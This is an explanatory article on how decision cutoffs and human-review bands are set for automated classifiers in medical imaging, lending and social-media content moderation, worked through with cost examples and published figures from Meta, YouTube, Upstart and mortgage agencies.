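When sensitivity and the share flagged both rise by one percentage point, the equation requires the share of healthy patients flagged to rise by one point too. This is where Youden's index stops improving. The rule therefore has the same flaw as the index: the rarer the condition, the more false alarms it produces for each case found. The two methods gave different cutoffs in the study because the researchers measured sensitivity in one set of patients and the share flagged in another. Rudolph and colleagues do describe their cutoffs as the upper limit of what a hospital could justify, and suggest that it might choose a cutoff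 between these and the default.

The study supports checking a default cutoff locally but offers only weak support for replacing it by formula. At the same default cutoff, the software detected fluid around the lungs in 76% of the inpatients who had it and 47% of the outpatients who had it. Sensitivity varied this much within one hospital, so a figure that a vendor measured elsewhere may be badly wrong for a particular clinic.

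### Letting radiologists choose

Zając, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *It depends*, tested prototypes of chest X-ray software with 13 radiologists at seven clinics and hospitals in Kenya and Denmark. They recommend letting users adjust the cutoffs, and the interviews contain several reasons to do so. Radiologists wanted a low cutoff for a collapsed lung, which may need a chest tube at once, and a higher one for scarring, which is not urgent. They were in effect using the cost method. One radiologist at a busy Kenyan hospital saw a use for a lower cutoff on Fridays, so that no critical case would be left on the list over a weekend with few doctors on call.

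One senior radiologist at a large Kenyan hospital would not want to set one cutoff for a whole department, because colleagues differ in ability. The same radiologist expected managers at private hospitals, which face more lawsuits, to insist on a setting that would "catch it all", even though the extra alerts would irritate some staff. Both junior and senior radiologists thought that trainees should see only findings that the software marked with very high confidence, since doubtful ones would confuse the trainees and make more work for their supervisors.

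The interviews also show why giving radiologists the controls may not be enough. One trainee called the setting "a bit arbitrary" because nobody could tell what effect a change would have. The last prototype included an estimate of the number of false alarms, but radiologists still found the consequences hard to imagine. Several wanted to try different settings on real cases and see what the software missed.

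These radiologists were discussing software that advises a person who reads every image. If one of them picks a poor cutoff, the software gives some useless alerts or fails to give a hint. Personal settings would be much harder to defend for rule-out, because whether anyone looked at a woman's mammogram could depend on which radiologist was on duty. Personal settings would also make the error rate almost impossible to measure, since each one would need its own confirmed outcomes.

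### Vendor or health service

The best argument for a vendor's cutoff is the amount of data behind it. To show with 95% confidence that a cutoff clears fewer than 3% of cancers, a screening program needs at least 99 confirmed cancers, none of which the software has cleared. At PRAIM's detection rate of 6.2 per 1,000, that means screening about 16,000 women. The median PRAIM site screened about 40,000 in 20 months and could collect enough cancers in eight months. A hospital that screens 5,000 women a year would need more than three years, and would then have to wait for interval cancers to appear. A fixed default also prevents a hospital from trying many cutoffs on a small sample and keeping one that happened to do well. If the software is certified, a hospital that changes the cutoff also has to make sure the certificate still covers how it uses the product.

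Even a large dataset from elsewhere doesn't settle how well the software will work in a new place. Ciurescu and colleagues pooled 14 studies to estimate the chance that the software scores a random exam with cancer higher than a random exam without it. The average was 0.89, but they estimate that the result in a new program could fall between 0.73 and 0.96. At the low end, a cutoff that safely cleared half of the exams elsewhere could clear many exams with cancer.

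The vendor also lacks information that only the health service has, such as how many radiologists a region can hire and how many sputum tests a laboratory can process, and it has no authority to decide how many false alarms are worth one cancer. Manila and Linköping made such decisions themselves, with little evidence about the cases they would gain or lose. None of the studies here compared patients' outcomes under a vendor's cutoff and a locally chosen one, so the case for local choice rests mainly on who has the relevant information and who bears the consequences.

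The regional or national program is probably best placed to set the cutoffs for rule-out in breast screening. It pays the radiologists, can pool outcomes from many hospitals and can learn about interval cancers from a cancer registry. The vendor could supply a table showing the share of exams cleared at each cutoff and the share of cancers among them, and the program could check the table against its own past exams before choosing a cutoff. A single hospital can check within a few weeks what share of exams is cleared, as the Manila team did with referrals, but unless the hospital is very large, it should leave the estimate of missed cancers to the program.

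## Who sets the cutoffs in lending

A lender can price its mistakes more easily than a hospital can, because approving someone who defaults and refusing someone who would have repaid both cost it money. A lender that earns $400 on a repaid loan and loses $4,000 on a default breaks even at a default risk of 400/4,400, or 9.1%. If no person reviews the applications, it should approve applicants below that risk and decline those above it.

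Underwriters, the employees who assess applications by hand, can improve on this. Say a review costs $60, and underwriters catch 70% of future defaulters but wrongly decline 10% of applicants who would have repaid. The cost formulas for fallible reviewers, with *M* = 4,000, *F* = 400 and *R* = 60, then give a band from 3.5% to 19.2%. The lender approves applicants below the band, declines those above it and refers the rest to an underwriter. The expected profit per application is:

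| Default risk | Approve | Refer | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $312 | $269 | $0 |
| 5% | $180 | $222 | $0 |
| 10% | –$40 | $144 | $0 |
| 15% | –$260 | $66 | $0 |
| 25% | –$700 | –$90 | $0 |

Consumer credit scores run the other way, so a lender that uses them approves the high numbers and declines the low ones.

A more expensive review narrows the band from both sides:

| Cost of a review | Band |
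|---|---|
| $60 | 3.5% to 19.2% |
| $100 | 4.9% to 16.7% |
| $150 | 6.7% to 13.5% |
| $200 | 8.5% to 10.3% |

The band disappears when a review costs about $218. Loan size matters just as much. If the loans were a tenth as large, earning $40 or losing $400, the band would disappear once a review cost more than about $22, so a $60 review would never pay for itself. This helps explain why software decides so many small loans while underwriters still handle mortgages.

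The interest rate also affects the cutoffs. A lender that charged riskier borrowers enough to earn $800 on a repaid loan would break even at a default risk of 16.7% instead of 9.1%, if the higher payments didn't cause more defaults. The $400 includes only the lender's lost profit and leaves out the harm to someone who can't get a loan to repair a car and loses a job because of it.

### Mortgage underwriting software

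The organization that buys or insures an American mortgage often sets the lower cutoff, rather than the lender. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy many of lenders' loans, the Federal Housing Administration (FHA) insures others, and each provides software that assesses applications by its own criteria. Fannie Mae's Desktop Underwriter returns "Approve" or "Refer with Caution", Freddie Mac's Loan Product Advisor returns "Accept" or "Caution", and the FHA's TOTAL scorecard returns "Accept" or "Refer".

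None of the three refuses an applicant because of credit risk, so each has only one cutoff. The FHA has the strictest rules for referred applications. The lender's underwriter must assess them manually, and the lender may not refuse one solely because of the scorecard's result. The FHA also requires lenders to downgrade some accepted applications to a referral whatever their score, for instance after a recent bankruptcy. A lender must underwrite a "Caution" loan manually to sell it to Freddie Mac.

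As described earlier, a Fannie Mae referral only sometimes leads to manual underwriting. Under Fannie Mae's *Selling Guide*, if a lender underwrites a loan by hand because serious errors in the credit report caused the referral, it loses a limited waiver of "representations and warranties", the lender's promises that the loan meets Fannie Mae's rules. A lender that breaks these promises may have to buy the loan back.

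A referral costs the lender more than the underwriter's time, because the lender also loses the waiver. If that loss added an expected $50 to the cost of each loan that an underwriter approves, the band in the example would shrink to between 5.1% and 16.7%. Some lenders may decide that manual underwriting isn't worth the trouble and refuse everyone the software refers. Although Fannie Mae never declined anybody, the cutoff for approval then becomes a cutoff for refusal too.

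The lender also has duties after an approval. Fannie Mae requires it to act if the credit report contains negative information that the software failed to consider and that would have changed the recommendation. If a lender finds wrong data in a loan it has already sold, it must determine whether the corrected loan still qualifies, either with a new "Approve/Eligible" result or, where appropriate, through manual underwriting. Fannie Mae also cancels the waiver if the data have changed by more than the permitted amount and the lender hasn't resubmitted the loan.

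Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and the FHA change the criteria in their own software, and a change applies to every lender that uses the software. A lender can add stricter rules, known as overlays, but it can't make the software approve more people. In practice, the lender controls the upper edge of the band by deciding which referred applications its underwriters take on.

### How many loans a person touches

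Upstart, an American company that uses AI to assess borrowers for banks, credit unions and investors, regularly publishes the share of its loans that involve no human work:

| Period | Fully automated | Loans counted |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 69% | All |
| Fourth quarter of 2022 | 82% | Personal loans |
| Fourth quarter of 2023 | 89% | Unsecured loans |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 92% | All, with exceptions below |
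| Second quarter of 2026 | 91% | All, with exceptions below |

The first figure comes from Upstart's *2021 Annual Report*, the second from AllMind's *UPST Q4 2022 Earnings Call*, the third from PYMNTS's *Upstart Says Automated Credit Origination Process Draws ‘Best Borrowers’*, and the last two from Upstart's *Form 10-Q/A* (2026). The counts aren't quite comparable, but the share clearly rose fast until 2023 and has changed little since.

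Upstart's latest figures for the share of loans that are fully automated leave out draws on a new credit line. For car loans and home equity credit lines, the figures cover only the steps up to approval, because some places require a person to act before the money goes out. Upstart also expects the share to vary with the mix of products. It reported that 82% of its personal loans were fully automated at the end of 2022, but only about a third of its loans through car dealerships were.

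The workload can grow even when the percentage of loans that involve a person is stable. Upstart made 372,599 loans in the second quarter of 2025 and 558,014 a year later, so the number that involved a person rose from roughly 30,000 to roughly 50,000. The 50,000 is probably somewhat too high, because the loan count includes draws on the new credit line. In the second quarter of 2026, Upstart spent $52.6 million on verifying borrowers and servicing loans, but it doesn't separate the two, so an outsider can't work out what a review costs.

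The 91% is a share of loans made, whereas coverage as used so far is a share of applications decided. Only 19.7% of the people who asked Upstart for a rate in that quarter got a loan. Some of the others turned down an offer, and some never got one. If staff worked only on the 9% of completed loans that were not fully automated, coverage would be about 98%. It would be lower if they also spent time on applications that didn't lead to a loan.

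The automated share can also rise without anyone moving a cutoff on default risk. According to Upstart, the increase in late 2022 came mainly from automating or dropping work that its loan operations team had done by hand. Besides predicting defaults, the company's models check income and identity and look for fraud, so an applicant with a very low risk of default may still need a person to look at a blurry payslip.

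The people who fund Upstart's loans strongly influence its cutoffs. In the first half of 2026, institutional investors bought 61% of the loans by value, banks and credit unions kept or bought 31%, and Upstart held the remaining 8%. Their target returns depend on their objectives and risk tolerance. If investors in the example would fund only loans with an expected profit of at least $100, the highest acceptable risk without a review would fall from 9.1% to 6.8%. Upstart expects investors and lenders to demand higher returns in a downturn, so approvals could tighten even if the model and its predictions stayed the same.

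In 2020 the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, gave Upstart a "no-action letter", a promise not to take enforcement action on certain matters. In return, Upstart had to report significant changes to its model before making them. In April 2022 Upstart told the CFPB that it planned to add a large number of variables, and the CFPB needed time to review them. The CFPB has since terminated the letter.

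### Overrides and credit committees

Staff can often override the cutoffs. Ordinary credit scores rise as risk falls, so lenders call an approval below the cutoff a low-side override and a rejection above it a high-side override. A typical policy requires a written reason for each override, reserves larger loans for more senior staff and limits the share of decisions that staff may override. A credit committee, usually made up of senior managers from lending, risk and finance, approves the cutoffs and these limits, and often decides the largest exceptions.

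The loan example shows why a lender might be stricter about overrides than about ordinary referrals. An applicant with a 25% risk has odds of default of 1 to 3. Approving this applicant is profitable only if new information lowers the risk below 9.1%, or odds of 1 to 10. That information must therefore be at least 3.3 times as common among people who repay as among people who default. Underwriters ordinarily approve 90% of people who repay and 30% of people who default, so their approval is only three times as common among those who repay. A branch manager who approved such applicants on evidence of that quality would lose about $40 per loan, even if gathering the evidence cost nothing.

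Overriding an approval requires weaker evidence than overriding a refusal. For an applicant with a 2% risk of default, a warning sign justifies refusal if it is at least 4.9 times as common among defaulters as among borrowers who repay. An underwriter's ordinary decline meets that threshold because it is seven times as common among defaulters (70% against 10%). An employee who happens to notice something that serious should probably act on it, but paying $60 to look for such a sign in every low-risk application would be a waste.

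Refusals are harder to learn from, though. The lender later finds out whether an applicant repaid if a manager overrode the cutoffs to approve the loan, but not if the manager overrode them to refuse it. An overly cautious manager can therefore refuse good applicants for years without those mistakes showing up in the manager's record.

### What bank supervisors expect

American bank supervisors publish guidance on managing the models behind lenders' cutoffs, but they don't set the cutoffs themselves. On April 17, 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued a new version with the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) covers the development, testing and use of models, checks on whether their predictions come true, clear responsibilities for staff, and products bought from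 vendors.

The new guidance replaces the version that banks had followed since 2011. It is explicitly not enforceable, so a bank will not face supervisory criticism for ignoring it. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It doesn't cover generative AI or AI agents, although the agencies plan to ask for information on how banks use them.

At the same time, the OCC withdrew its 1997 guidance on credit scoring, which had dealt specifically with overrides. The new guidance covers complex quantitative methods but excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical or economic theory behind them. It clearly covers a model that predicts defaults, but its application to a rule such as "refer everyone above 3.5%" is less clear. The rule should be covered if the lender derived it from predicted losses, but it might not be if a committee picked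 the number by habit, even though the choice of number could affect who gets a loan more than a small improvement in the model would.

Supervisors can still act under other rules against unsafe lending or unlawful discrimination. What has weakened is the expectation that a bank can explain its cutoffs before anything goes wrong. (In the European Union, court rulings on credit scores limit refusals that rest on a score alone.)

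Upstart has applied for a national bank charter, so it could soon come under the OCC directly. Its assets of about $3.2 billion are far below the $30 billion mark, but OCC guidance can also be relevant to a smaller bank with many complex models. That very likely describes a bank built around AI lending.

### Scores with an uncertainty rating

A lender can also rate the uncertainty of each score instead of fixing a band. Pugnana's 2024 doctoral thesis, *Topics in Selective Prediction*, presents Leasing Score Prediction, a system used in the leasing industry. It predicts credit risk and labels each prediction with an uncertainty rating. Pugnana compares this with a banker who, when unsure about an application, asks for more financial documents or consults an expert.

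The ratings come from a method for deciding which predictions to withhold. Most such methods try to make the remaining predictions as accurate as possible, but when few people default, even a model that predicts repayment for everybody has high accuracy. In one of Pugnana's experiments on credit data, accuracy rose from 94% to 98% as the share of withheld predictions rose from about 1% to 25%, but these figures don't show how many of the defaulters the model would have caught.

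Aiming for accuracy also treats both errors as equally bad. In the example, people would review applicants with a 40% risk before those near the break-even risk of 9.1%, even though the lender should decline anyone with a 40% risk.

*AUC-based Selective Classification* (2022) proposes a method that withholds predictions so that the model ranks the remaining applicants better. It measures ranking by AUC, the chance that a random defaulter has a higher risk score than a random borrower who repays. This suits credit scoring, where a lender mostly needs to know which applicants are riskier than others, but AUC doesn't account for what a default or a refusal costs.

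A lender therefore has to consider the rating and the score together. If an applicant's predicted risk is 40% and the true figure could be between 30% and 50%, the lender should decline. If the prediction is 8% and the true figure could be between 2% and 14%, a review may well be worth $60. Sending every "uncertain" application to an underwriter would waste reviews on applicants like the first, but sending only those with middling scores would miss some whose predictions are very uncertain.

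### Applicants who leave no repayment record

The lower cutoff is fairly easy to check. Everyone below it gets a loan, so the lender eventually sees how many default. Inside the band, the lender sees repayment outcomes only for the people its underwriters approved, and above the upper cutoff it sees no repayment outcomes.

This can mislead a lender that updates its model. Suppose 1,000 applicants with an 8% risk of default go to underwriters, who approve 828 who will repay and 24 who will default. Only 2.8% of the loans go bad. A model trained on those loans alone may estimate such applicants' risk at 2.8%, which is below the lower cutoff of 3.5%. The lender then approves the next 1,000 without a review, and 80 of them default. Its expected profit falls from about $175 per application to $48, because the 2.8% default rate was a result of the underwriters' screening.

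The upper cutoff suffers most from missing outcomes because it depends so heavily on how many defaulters the underwriters catch:

| Share of defaulters caught | Lower cutoff | Upper cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.9% | 12.7% |
| 70% | 3.5% | 19.2% |
| 90% | 2.7% | 39.5% |

To measure that share, the lender needs to know what happened to the people its underwriters declined. Lenders can guess at this using statistical methods known as reject inference. The simplest method assumes that declined applicants would have defaulted as often as approved ones with the same score. That assumption is false if the underwriters are any good, because the people they declined would then be more likely to default than the people they approved at the same score.

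Upstart's *2025 Annual Report* describes a better source of evidence. The model that the company released at the end of 2025 also learns from past applicants who never borrowed through Upstart but took similar loans elsewhere. The improvement in accuracy was reportedly more than 100 times as large on loans that Upstart had not previously won. That ratio means little without the size of either improvement, since 100 times a tiny gain may still be small. The outside loans also leave out people whom every lender refused, who are probably concentrated above the upper cutoff. Some applicants who borrowed elsewhere may have repaid only because a competitor offered them a lower rate.

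The most reliable check is to lend to a random sample of the people the cutoffs would decline, after underwriters record what they would have decided. With 200 applicants at a 25% risk, the lender in the example should expect about 50 defaults, $140,000 in loan losses and $12,000 in review costs. If the underwriters had wanted to decline 35 of the 50 who defaulted, the estimated catch rate would be 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 55% to 82%. That puts the upper cutoff between 14% and 28%, a fairly rough answer for a test that costs $152,000. The test would also leave about 50 people with a default on their record, which is a good reason to keep it small or forgive some of the debt.

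Lenders do pay for information in less extreme ways. In June 2026, 51% of the loans that Upstart held itself were for research and development, mostly to test its models on newer kinds of loan. Because these were not random approvals of people Upstart would otherwise have refused, they are weaker evidence of where an upper cutoff belongs.

### Discretion and minority applicants

An underwriter can notice good reasons to approve someone whom a model would refuse, but can also treat applicants differently because of their race. Whether review helps minority applicants overall depends on what the lender would do without it. Suppose underwriters wrongly decline 15% of minority applicants who would repay, instead of the usual 10%. At a default risk of 6%, they approve 817 of 1,000 minority applicants and 864 of 1,000 others. The software would have approved all of them without review, so the band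 hurts both groups, and minority applicants more. At a default risk of 15%, the same underwriters approve 768 of 1,000 minority applicants and 810 of 1,000 others. Here the software would have refused everyone, so abolishing the band would leave minority applicants worse off, even though the underwriters treat them just as unequally.

The best evidence on the size of the bias comes from mortgages, where researchers can compare lenders' decisions with the software's recommendations. In 2022 the economists Neil Bhutta, Aurel Hizmo and Daniel Ringo found that the underwriting software, which does not use race, approved minority applicants less often than white applicants. Differences in credit scores, debts and other recorded risks explained most of the gap in refusals. One to two percentage points remained, and part of that seemed to reflect risks the researchers could not observe directly.

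That gives biased treatment a much smaller role than earlier research suggested, but it is an average over all applications, including the many that the software approves and lenders have little reason to refuse. If most of the unequal treatment happens among referred applicants, a gap of one or two points overall could be considerably wider for them. The software also refers a larger share of minority applicants to underwriters, so they depend more on the underwriter's judgment.

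Economists Marco Giacoletti, Rawley Heimer and Edison Yu found that the gap in approvals between Black and white applicants narrowed toward the end of the month, when loan officers were under pressure to meet monthly targets. Applicants' finances presumably don't improve then, so this suggests that officers' discretion causes part of the gap.

Removing the discretion would not necessarily help the applicants it harms. A lender that wanted to reduce the gap could automatically approve more people just above the lower cutoff, since underwriters can only take approvals away from that group. It could keep human review for people whom the software would otherwise refuse. In the example, raising the lower cutoff from 3.5% to 5% would cost the lender at most $42 per affected application. It would also spare about 12% of the applicants in that range a refusal, and most of that 12% would repay their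 loans.

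## Who sets the cutoffs in content moderation

Social media platforms set their own cutoffs, by policy area and sometimes by language or region, and rarely publish them. They do so even though most of the harm from their mistakes falls on the people who write and read posts. A platform bears a much smaller share of that harm than a lender does, since a lender loses money both when it approves a bad loan and when it rejects a good one.

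### From a score to a removal

*An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation* (Kayyali, 2025) describes hate speech classifiers with one cutoff for automatic removal and a lower one for human review. Below the lower cutoff, nothing happens unless a user reports the post. Platforms can use other cutoffs for milder measures, such as putting a warning screen over a graphic video or showing a post to fewer people.

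Meta ranks posts for review by severity, spread and likelihood of a violation, so when severity and spread are equal, the most likely violations come first. The budget method instead puts cases scored near 0.5 first when both kinds of error are equally bad. The orders differ because the two systems treat unreviewed cases differently. Under the budget method, the system would flag an unreviewed case scored 0.80, so a review could only prevent a false alarm. In Meta's queue, a post scored 0.80 normally stays up while it waits for review, so there is an 80% chance that it is doing harm during that time. It should therefore come before an equally severe and popular post scored 0.50.

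According to Meta, reviewers used to spend most of their time on posts that users had reported, many of them trivial or clearly harmless. Software now also handles some of those reports and can close them without a person reviewing them.

Meta reviews some posts again before removing them. According to its *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system* (2024), the company ranks these posts by the chance that removal would be a mistake, the sensitivity of the topic, the expected audience, the severity of the penalty and who posted them. In October 2021, about 660,000 users and other entities, such as pages, were on lists that entitled them to this extra review. The lists included journalists, dissidents, politicians and valuable advertisers. The advertisers were included partly "to protect revenue".

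In the cost method's terms, cross-check assigns a higher cost to some false alarms than to others. That makes sense for a post with a million readers but is harder to defend for a user who buys a lot of advertising. Meta reviewed several thousand cases a day this way while removing millions of posts, so very few users benefited.

### What the public can see

Meta publishes the factors it uses to rank its review queue, the number of posts it acts on in each policy area, and estimates of how often it removes posts by mistake. It sometimes announces that it has raised or lowered a cutoff, but it normally keeps the cutoff values private. The best-known values come from a leak.

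After Hamas attacked Israel on October 7, 2023, hateful comments surged on Instagram. Purnell, Schechner and Horwitz (2023), in *Inside Meta, Debate Over What’s Fair in Suppressing Comments*, reported that Meta tightened its automatic filters for the region, and then again for the Palestinian territories alone. According to Ynet's *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war*, which cites their investigation, Meta lowered the cutoff from the usual 80% to 40%, and then to 25% for the Palestinian territories.

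If the scores were calibrated and nobody checked the comments, a cutoff of 80% would imply that suppressing a harmless comment is four times as bad as missing an abusive one. A cutoff of 25% would imply that it is only a third as bad. Under these assumptions, Meta was giving harmless comments from the Palestinian territories a twelfth of their usual weight.

A Meta spokesperson said that more of the comments from Palestinians broke the rules. That alone would not justify a lower cutoff, because calibrated scores already account for how common abuse is. A lower cutoff could make sense if abuse had risen and the classifier had not adjusted, leaving its scores too low. But the ratio of abusive to harmless comments would have to be 12 times what the classifier assumed for a comment scored 25% to have a true risk of 80%.

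Meta also lowered its cutoffs for removing posts from Israel and Gaza, in every language, under its rules on graphic violence, hate speech, incitement and bullying. The Oversight Board, a body of outside experts that reviews Meta's decisions, reported in *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* that the change made Meta less likely to miss violations but also led it to remove a great deal of harmless material about the war, such as a video of the aftermath of a strike at Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza. The measures were supposed to be temporary, but Meta had still not restored the old cutoffs by December 11, according to PBS's *Meta’s Oversight Board reversed initial decisions to remove 2 videos*.

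### Higher cutoffs in 2025

In January 2025, Meta moved its cutoffs in the other direction. Zuckerberg (2025), Meta's chief executive, announced in *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes* that automatic filters would look only for illegal content and severe violations, and that Meta would act on less serious violations only after a user reported them. The filters would also need "much higher confidence" before removing a post. He described this as a tradeoff in which Meta would "catch less bad stuff" but take down fewer innocent people's posts. This was an unusually clear public statement about which error a cutoff should favor, but Zuckerberg did not give a numerical cutoff.

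Meta estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes, not counting its actions against large spam attacks. It then turned off the automated systems that made too many errors, raised the cutoffs of others and sometimes required several reviews before a removal, according to its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025). Meta says mistakes in the United States had halved by the end of March. By the summer they had fallen by more than 75%, according to its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025).

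Those figures seem to describe the number of mistakes, which also falls when a platform removes less. EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* (2025) reports that between the first quarters of 2024 and 2025, removals for hateful conduct fell from 7.4 million to 3.4 million, and actions against bullying from 7.9 million to 5.1 million. These are not US figures, so the comparison is rough, but much of the initial halving could have come from removing fewer posts, with no gain in accuracy. The later drop of more than 75% is harder to explain that way.

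To track harmful content, Meta estimates prevalence, which in its reports means the share of all content views that go to posts that break the rules. Most areas changed little. Bullying on Facebook rose slightly in early 2025, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%. Violent and graphic content on Facebook rose much more:

| Quarter | Share of views | Meta's main explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth of 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | – |
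| First of 2025 | about 0.09% | More such posts, and the effort to reduce mistakes |
| Third of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | New training and procedures for the reviewers who label samples |
| Fourth of 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjusted automatic detection |
| Second of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

The share roughly tripled in a year and a half, but the higher cutoffs explain only part of that. Meta attributed a rise in the second quarter of 2025 to its effort to reduce mistakes, and said it had taken steps to limit the effect. A change in labeling can also raise the measured figure without anyone seeing more violence.

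The stable figures elsewhere are also only partly reassuring, because Meta loosened its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender when it raised the cutoffs. A post that the old rules prohibited and the new ones allow no longer counts as a violation, however many people see it.

The reports therefore support Zuckerberg's claim that the change was a tradeoff, at least for violent content. But Meta counts mistakes in posts and harmful content in views, so nobody outside the company can work out how many more violations it left up for each mistaken removal it avoided.

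### Precision and false positives

Meta's *Precision* (2025) defines its main measure of mistakes:

precision = correct removals / all removals

To estimate precision, people label a sample of removed posts. Sometimes two people label the same post, and a third settles any disagreement. The first worldwide figures Meta published were for the third quarter of 2025, when precision was more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, according to its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). By the middle of 2026, precision was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

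Meta's false-positive volume, the estimated number of posts it removed by mistake, was more than 36.5 million on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025, or about 570,000 a day in total, as Nightingale reported in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*. Meta also describes these mistakes as less than 0.1% of everything people posted. The percentage is small because people produced hundreds of billions of posts and comments that quarter and Meta removed less than 1% of them. For someone whose post Meta has removed, the relevant figure is the share of removals that were mistakes, which was about one in ten.

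If precision was 90% and 36.5 million removals were mistakes, Facebook removed about 365 million posts in three months. If precision fell by one percentage point and the number of removals stayed the same, Facebook would wrongly remove another 3.65 million posts a quarter, or about 40,000 a day. Such a fall can be hard to detect, because an estimate of precision from a random sample of 10,000 removals would have a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points, or about two million posts a quarter.

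A single precision figure for a whole platform is also a poor measure of how accurately the platform moderates political speech, because most of the content counted is spam. In the first quarter of 2025, Meta acted on 366 million pieces of spam and 3.4 million pieces of hateful conduct. If half of the hateful-conduct removals and 9% of the spam removals had been wrong, combined precision would have been 90.6%, compared with 91% for spam alone.

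Meta recognizes this problem in *False Positive Volume* (2025). The company estimates precision separately for each policy area, multiplies each area's error rate by its number of removals, and adds up the results. If a category has too few samples, though, Meta uses the precision of a broader group, so it may overestimate precision in a small category where the software works badly.

A classifier can be much less accurate in one language than it is on average. According to documents leaked from Facebook in 2020 and cited by Kayyali, the company's algorithms for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic content "77 percent of the time". If that means 77% of the deletions were wrong, precision was 23%. The figure is old, but someone looking only at a worldwide average would not have seen the problem.

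Precision does not reveal the cutoff either, because it combines removals by software with removals by people and averages over posts far above the cutoff and posts just above it. Suppose the system in the example with 10,000 cases removed all 300 cases scored 0.95 and 25 of those scored 0.40. Precision would be about 91%, even though 15 of the 25 cases scored 0.40 were harmless.

### Language models in the review queue

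Meta (2026) announced in March that more advanced AI would take over much of its enforcement "over the next few years" and that it would rely less on outside contractors. People would still make high-impact decisions, including those about appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) adds that a model takes over only after it has consistently outperformed the existing systems in all of Meta's tests, which include a comparison with the company's most experienced reviewers.

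By the spring of 2025, Meta was using large language models to take posts out of its review queues when the models were highly confident that the posts broke no rule. When a post falls in the first classifier's deferral band, a second classifier can now rule it out, and a person sees it only if the second is also unsure, so sending more posts to review no longer means that people look at more posts.

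Meta moved quickly after the announcement. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, June 25, 2026) reported that AI was doing half of Meta's content review. The headline is misleading because the 90% figure is a share of review requests for some types of content, not of staff. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which summarizes a Financial Times investigation, says that Meta planned for AI to handle more than 90% of those requests by the end of the year.

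Meta told the Financial Times that in its tests the language models made 13% fewer errors than people and caught 10% more violations. If reviewers were wrong about 10% of posts, for example, the models would be wrong about 8.7%. One employee objected that the models still removed or hid harmless posts and that there was too little oversight for such a fast rollout. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) also mentions complaints about inadequate performance measures, which Meta rejects.

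Even if Meta's test results are right and its model is better than reviewers on average, the model should not necessarily decide every post. If the model were wrong about half of the hardest tenth of posts, and reviewers about 30% of them, sending only that tenth to people would lower the overall error rate from 8.7% to 6.7%. Meta has published overall comparisons and results for particular kinds of violation, but no comparison for uncertain posts. For instance, one system caught twice as much sexual solicitation as Meta's review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes.

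The figures published so far don't show a surge in wrongful removals. Between late 2025 and mid-2026, precision barely changed on Facebook and improved on Instagram. Nudity and sexual content on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% of views to 0.07–0.08%, a drop Meta attributes to language models.

But these averages could hide problems in smaller areas. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the company has also begun to use AI to help measure prevalence. If the measurement model misses the same coded insults as the removal model, the reports will not include those insults. The report also discloses a bug that more than doubled false positives for a "very brief period" in late 2025, but does not give the number of posts affected.

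### YouTube without its reviewers

YouTube had to make a similar change quickly in 2020, when it sent its reviewers home because of the pandemic. According to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), it could limit removals to what the remaining reviewers could handle and leave more harmful videos up, or let software remove more videos without review and take down more harmless ones. YouTube chose the second option, and accepted even lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety.

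| | First quarter of 2020 | Second quarter of 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 5.6 million | 11.4 million |
| Removed for violent extremism | about 260,000 | 921,000 |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated | about 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |

Most of these counts come from TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*, and the count of first-quarter reinstatements comes from The Independent's *YouTube removes record number of videos as human moderators replaced by AI*. Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020) adds that software was the first to detect 95% of the removed videos. That figure can include videos that a person decided to remove after software detected them, so it isn't the share removed without human review.

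The 161,000 reinstated videos are only 1.4% of the 11.4 million, but the true share of mistakes was probably much higher. YouTube says that in a normal quarter its reviewers find that millions of videos flagged by software break no rule. With far fewer reviewers, many such videos may have stayed down.

YouTube limited the damage by using, in effect, a higher cutoff for punishing a creator than for removing a video. A channel usually gets a strike when YouTube removes one of its videos, and several strikes can close the channel. But when YouTube removed a video without human review, it gave no strike unless it was very confident that the video broke its rules. The Oversight Board worries that without such a distinction, automated removals on Meta's platforms can add up fast enough to disable an account.

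Later in 2020, YouTube brought human moderators back, as YouGov's *YouTube brings back human moderators* reported.

### When the affected user has to start the review

When review happens on appeal, the user has to trigger the deferral, regardless of how uncertain the classifier was. Reviewers see a removed post only if the user noticed the removal, knew how to appeal and thought it worth the trouble.

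Appeals are therefore a poor measure of how often the software is wrong. YouTube's users appealed fewer than 3% of removals, and half of those appeals succeeded. Very different error rates could produce that pattern, as these two invented platforms show:

| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Removals | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrongful removals | 200 | 1,000 |
| Appeals from wronged users | 140 | 140 |
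| Appeals from other users | 140 | 140 |
| Appeals that succeed | 50% | 50% |
| Wrongful removals that stand | 60 | 860 |

Platform B makes five times as many mistakes as Platform A, but most of the users it wrongs don't appeal, so the two platforms' appeal figures are the same. Reviewers could detect the difference in mistakes only by checking a random sample of removals, like the one Meta uses to measure precision.

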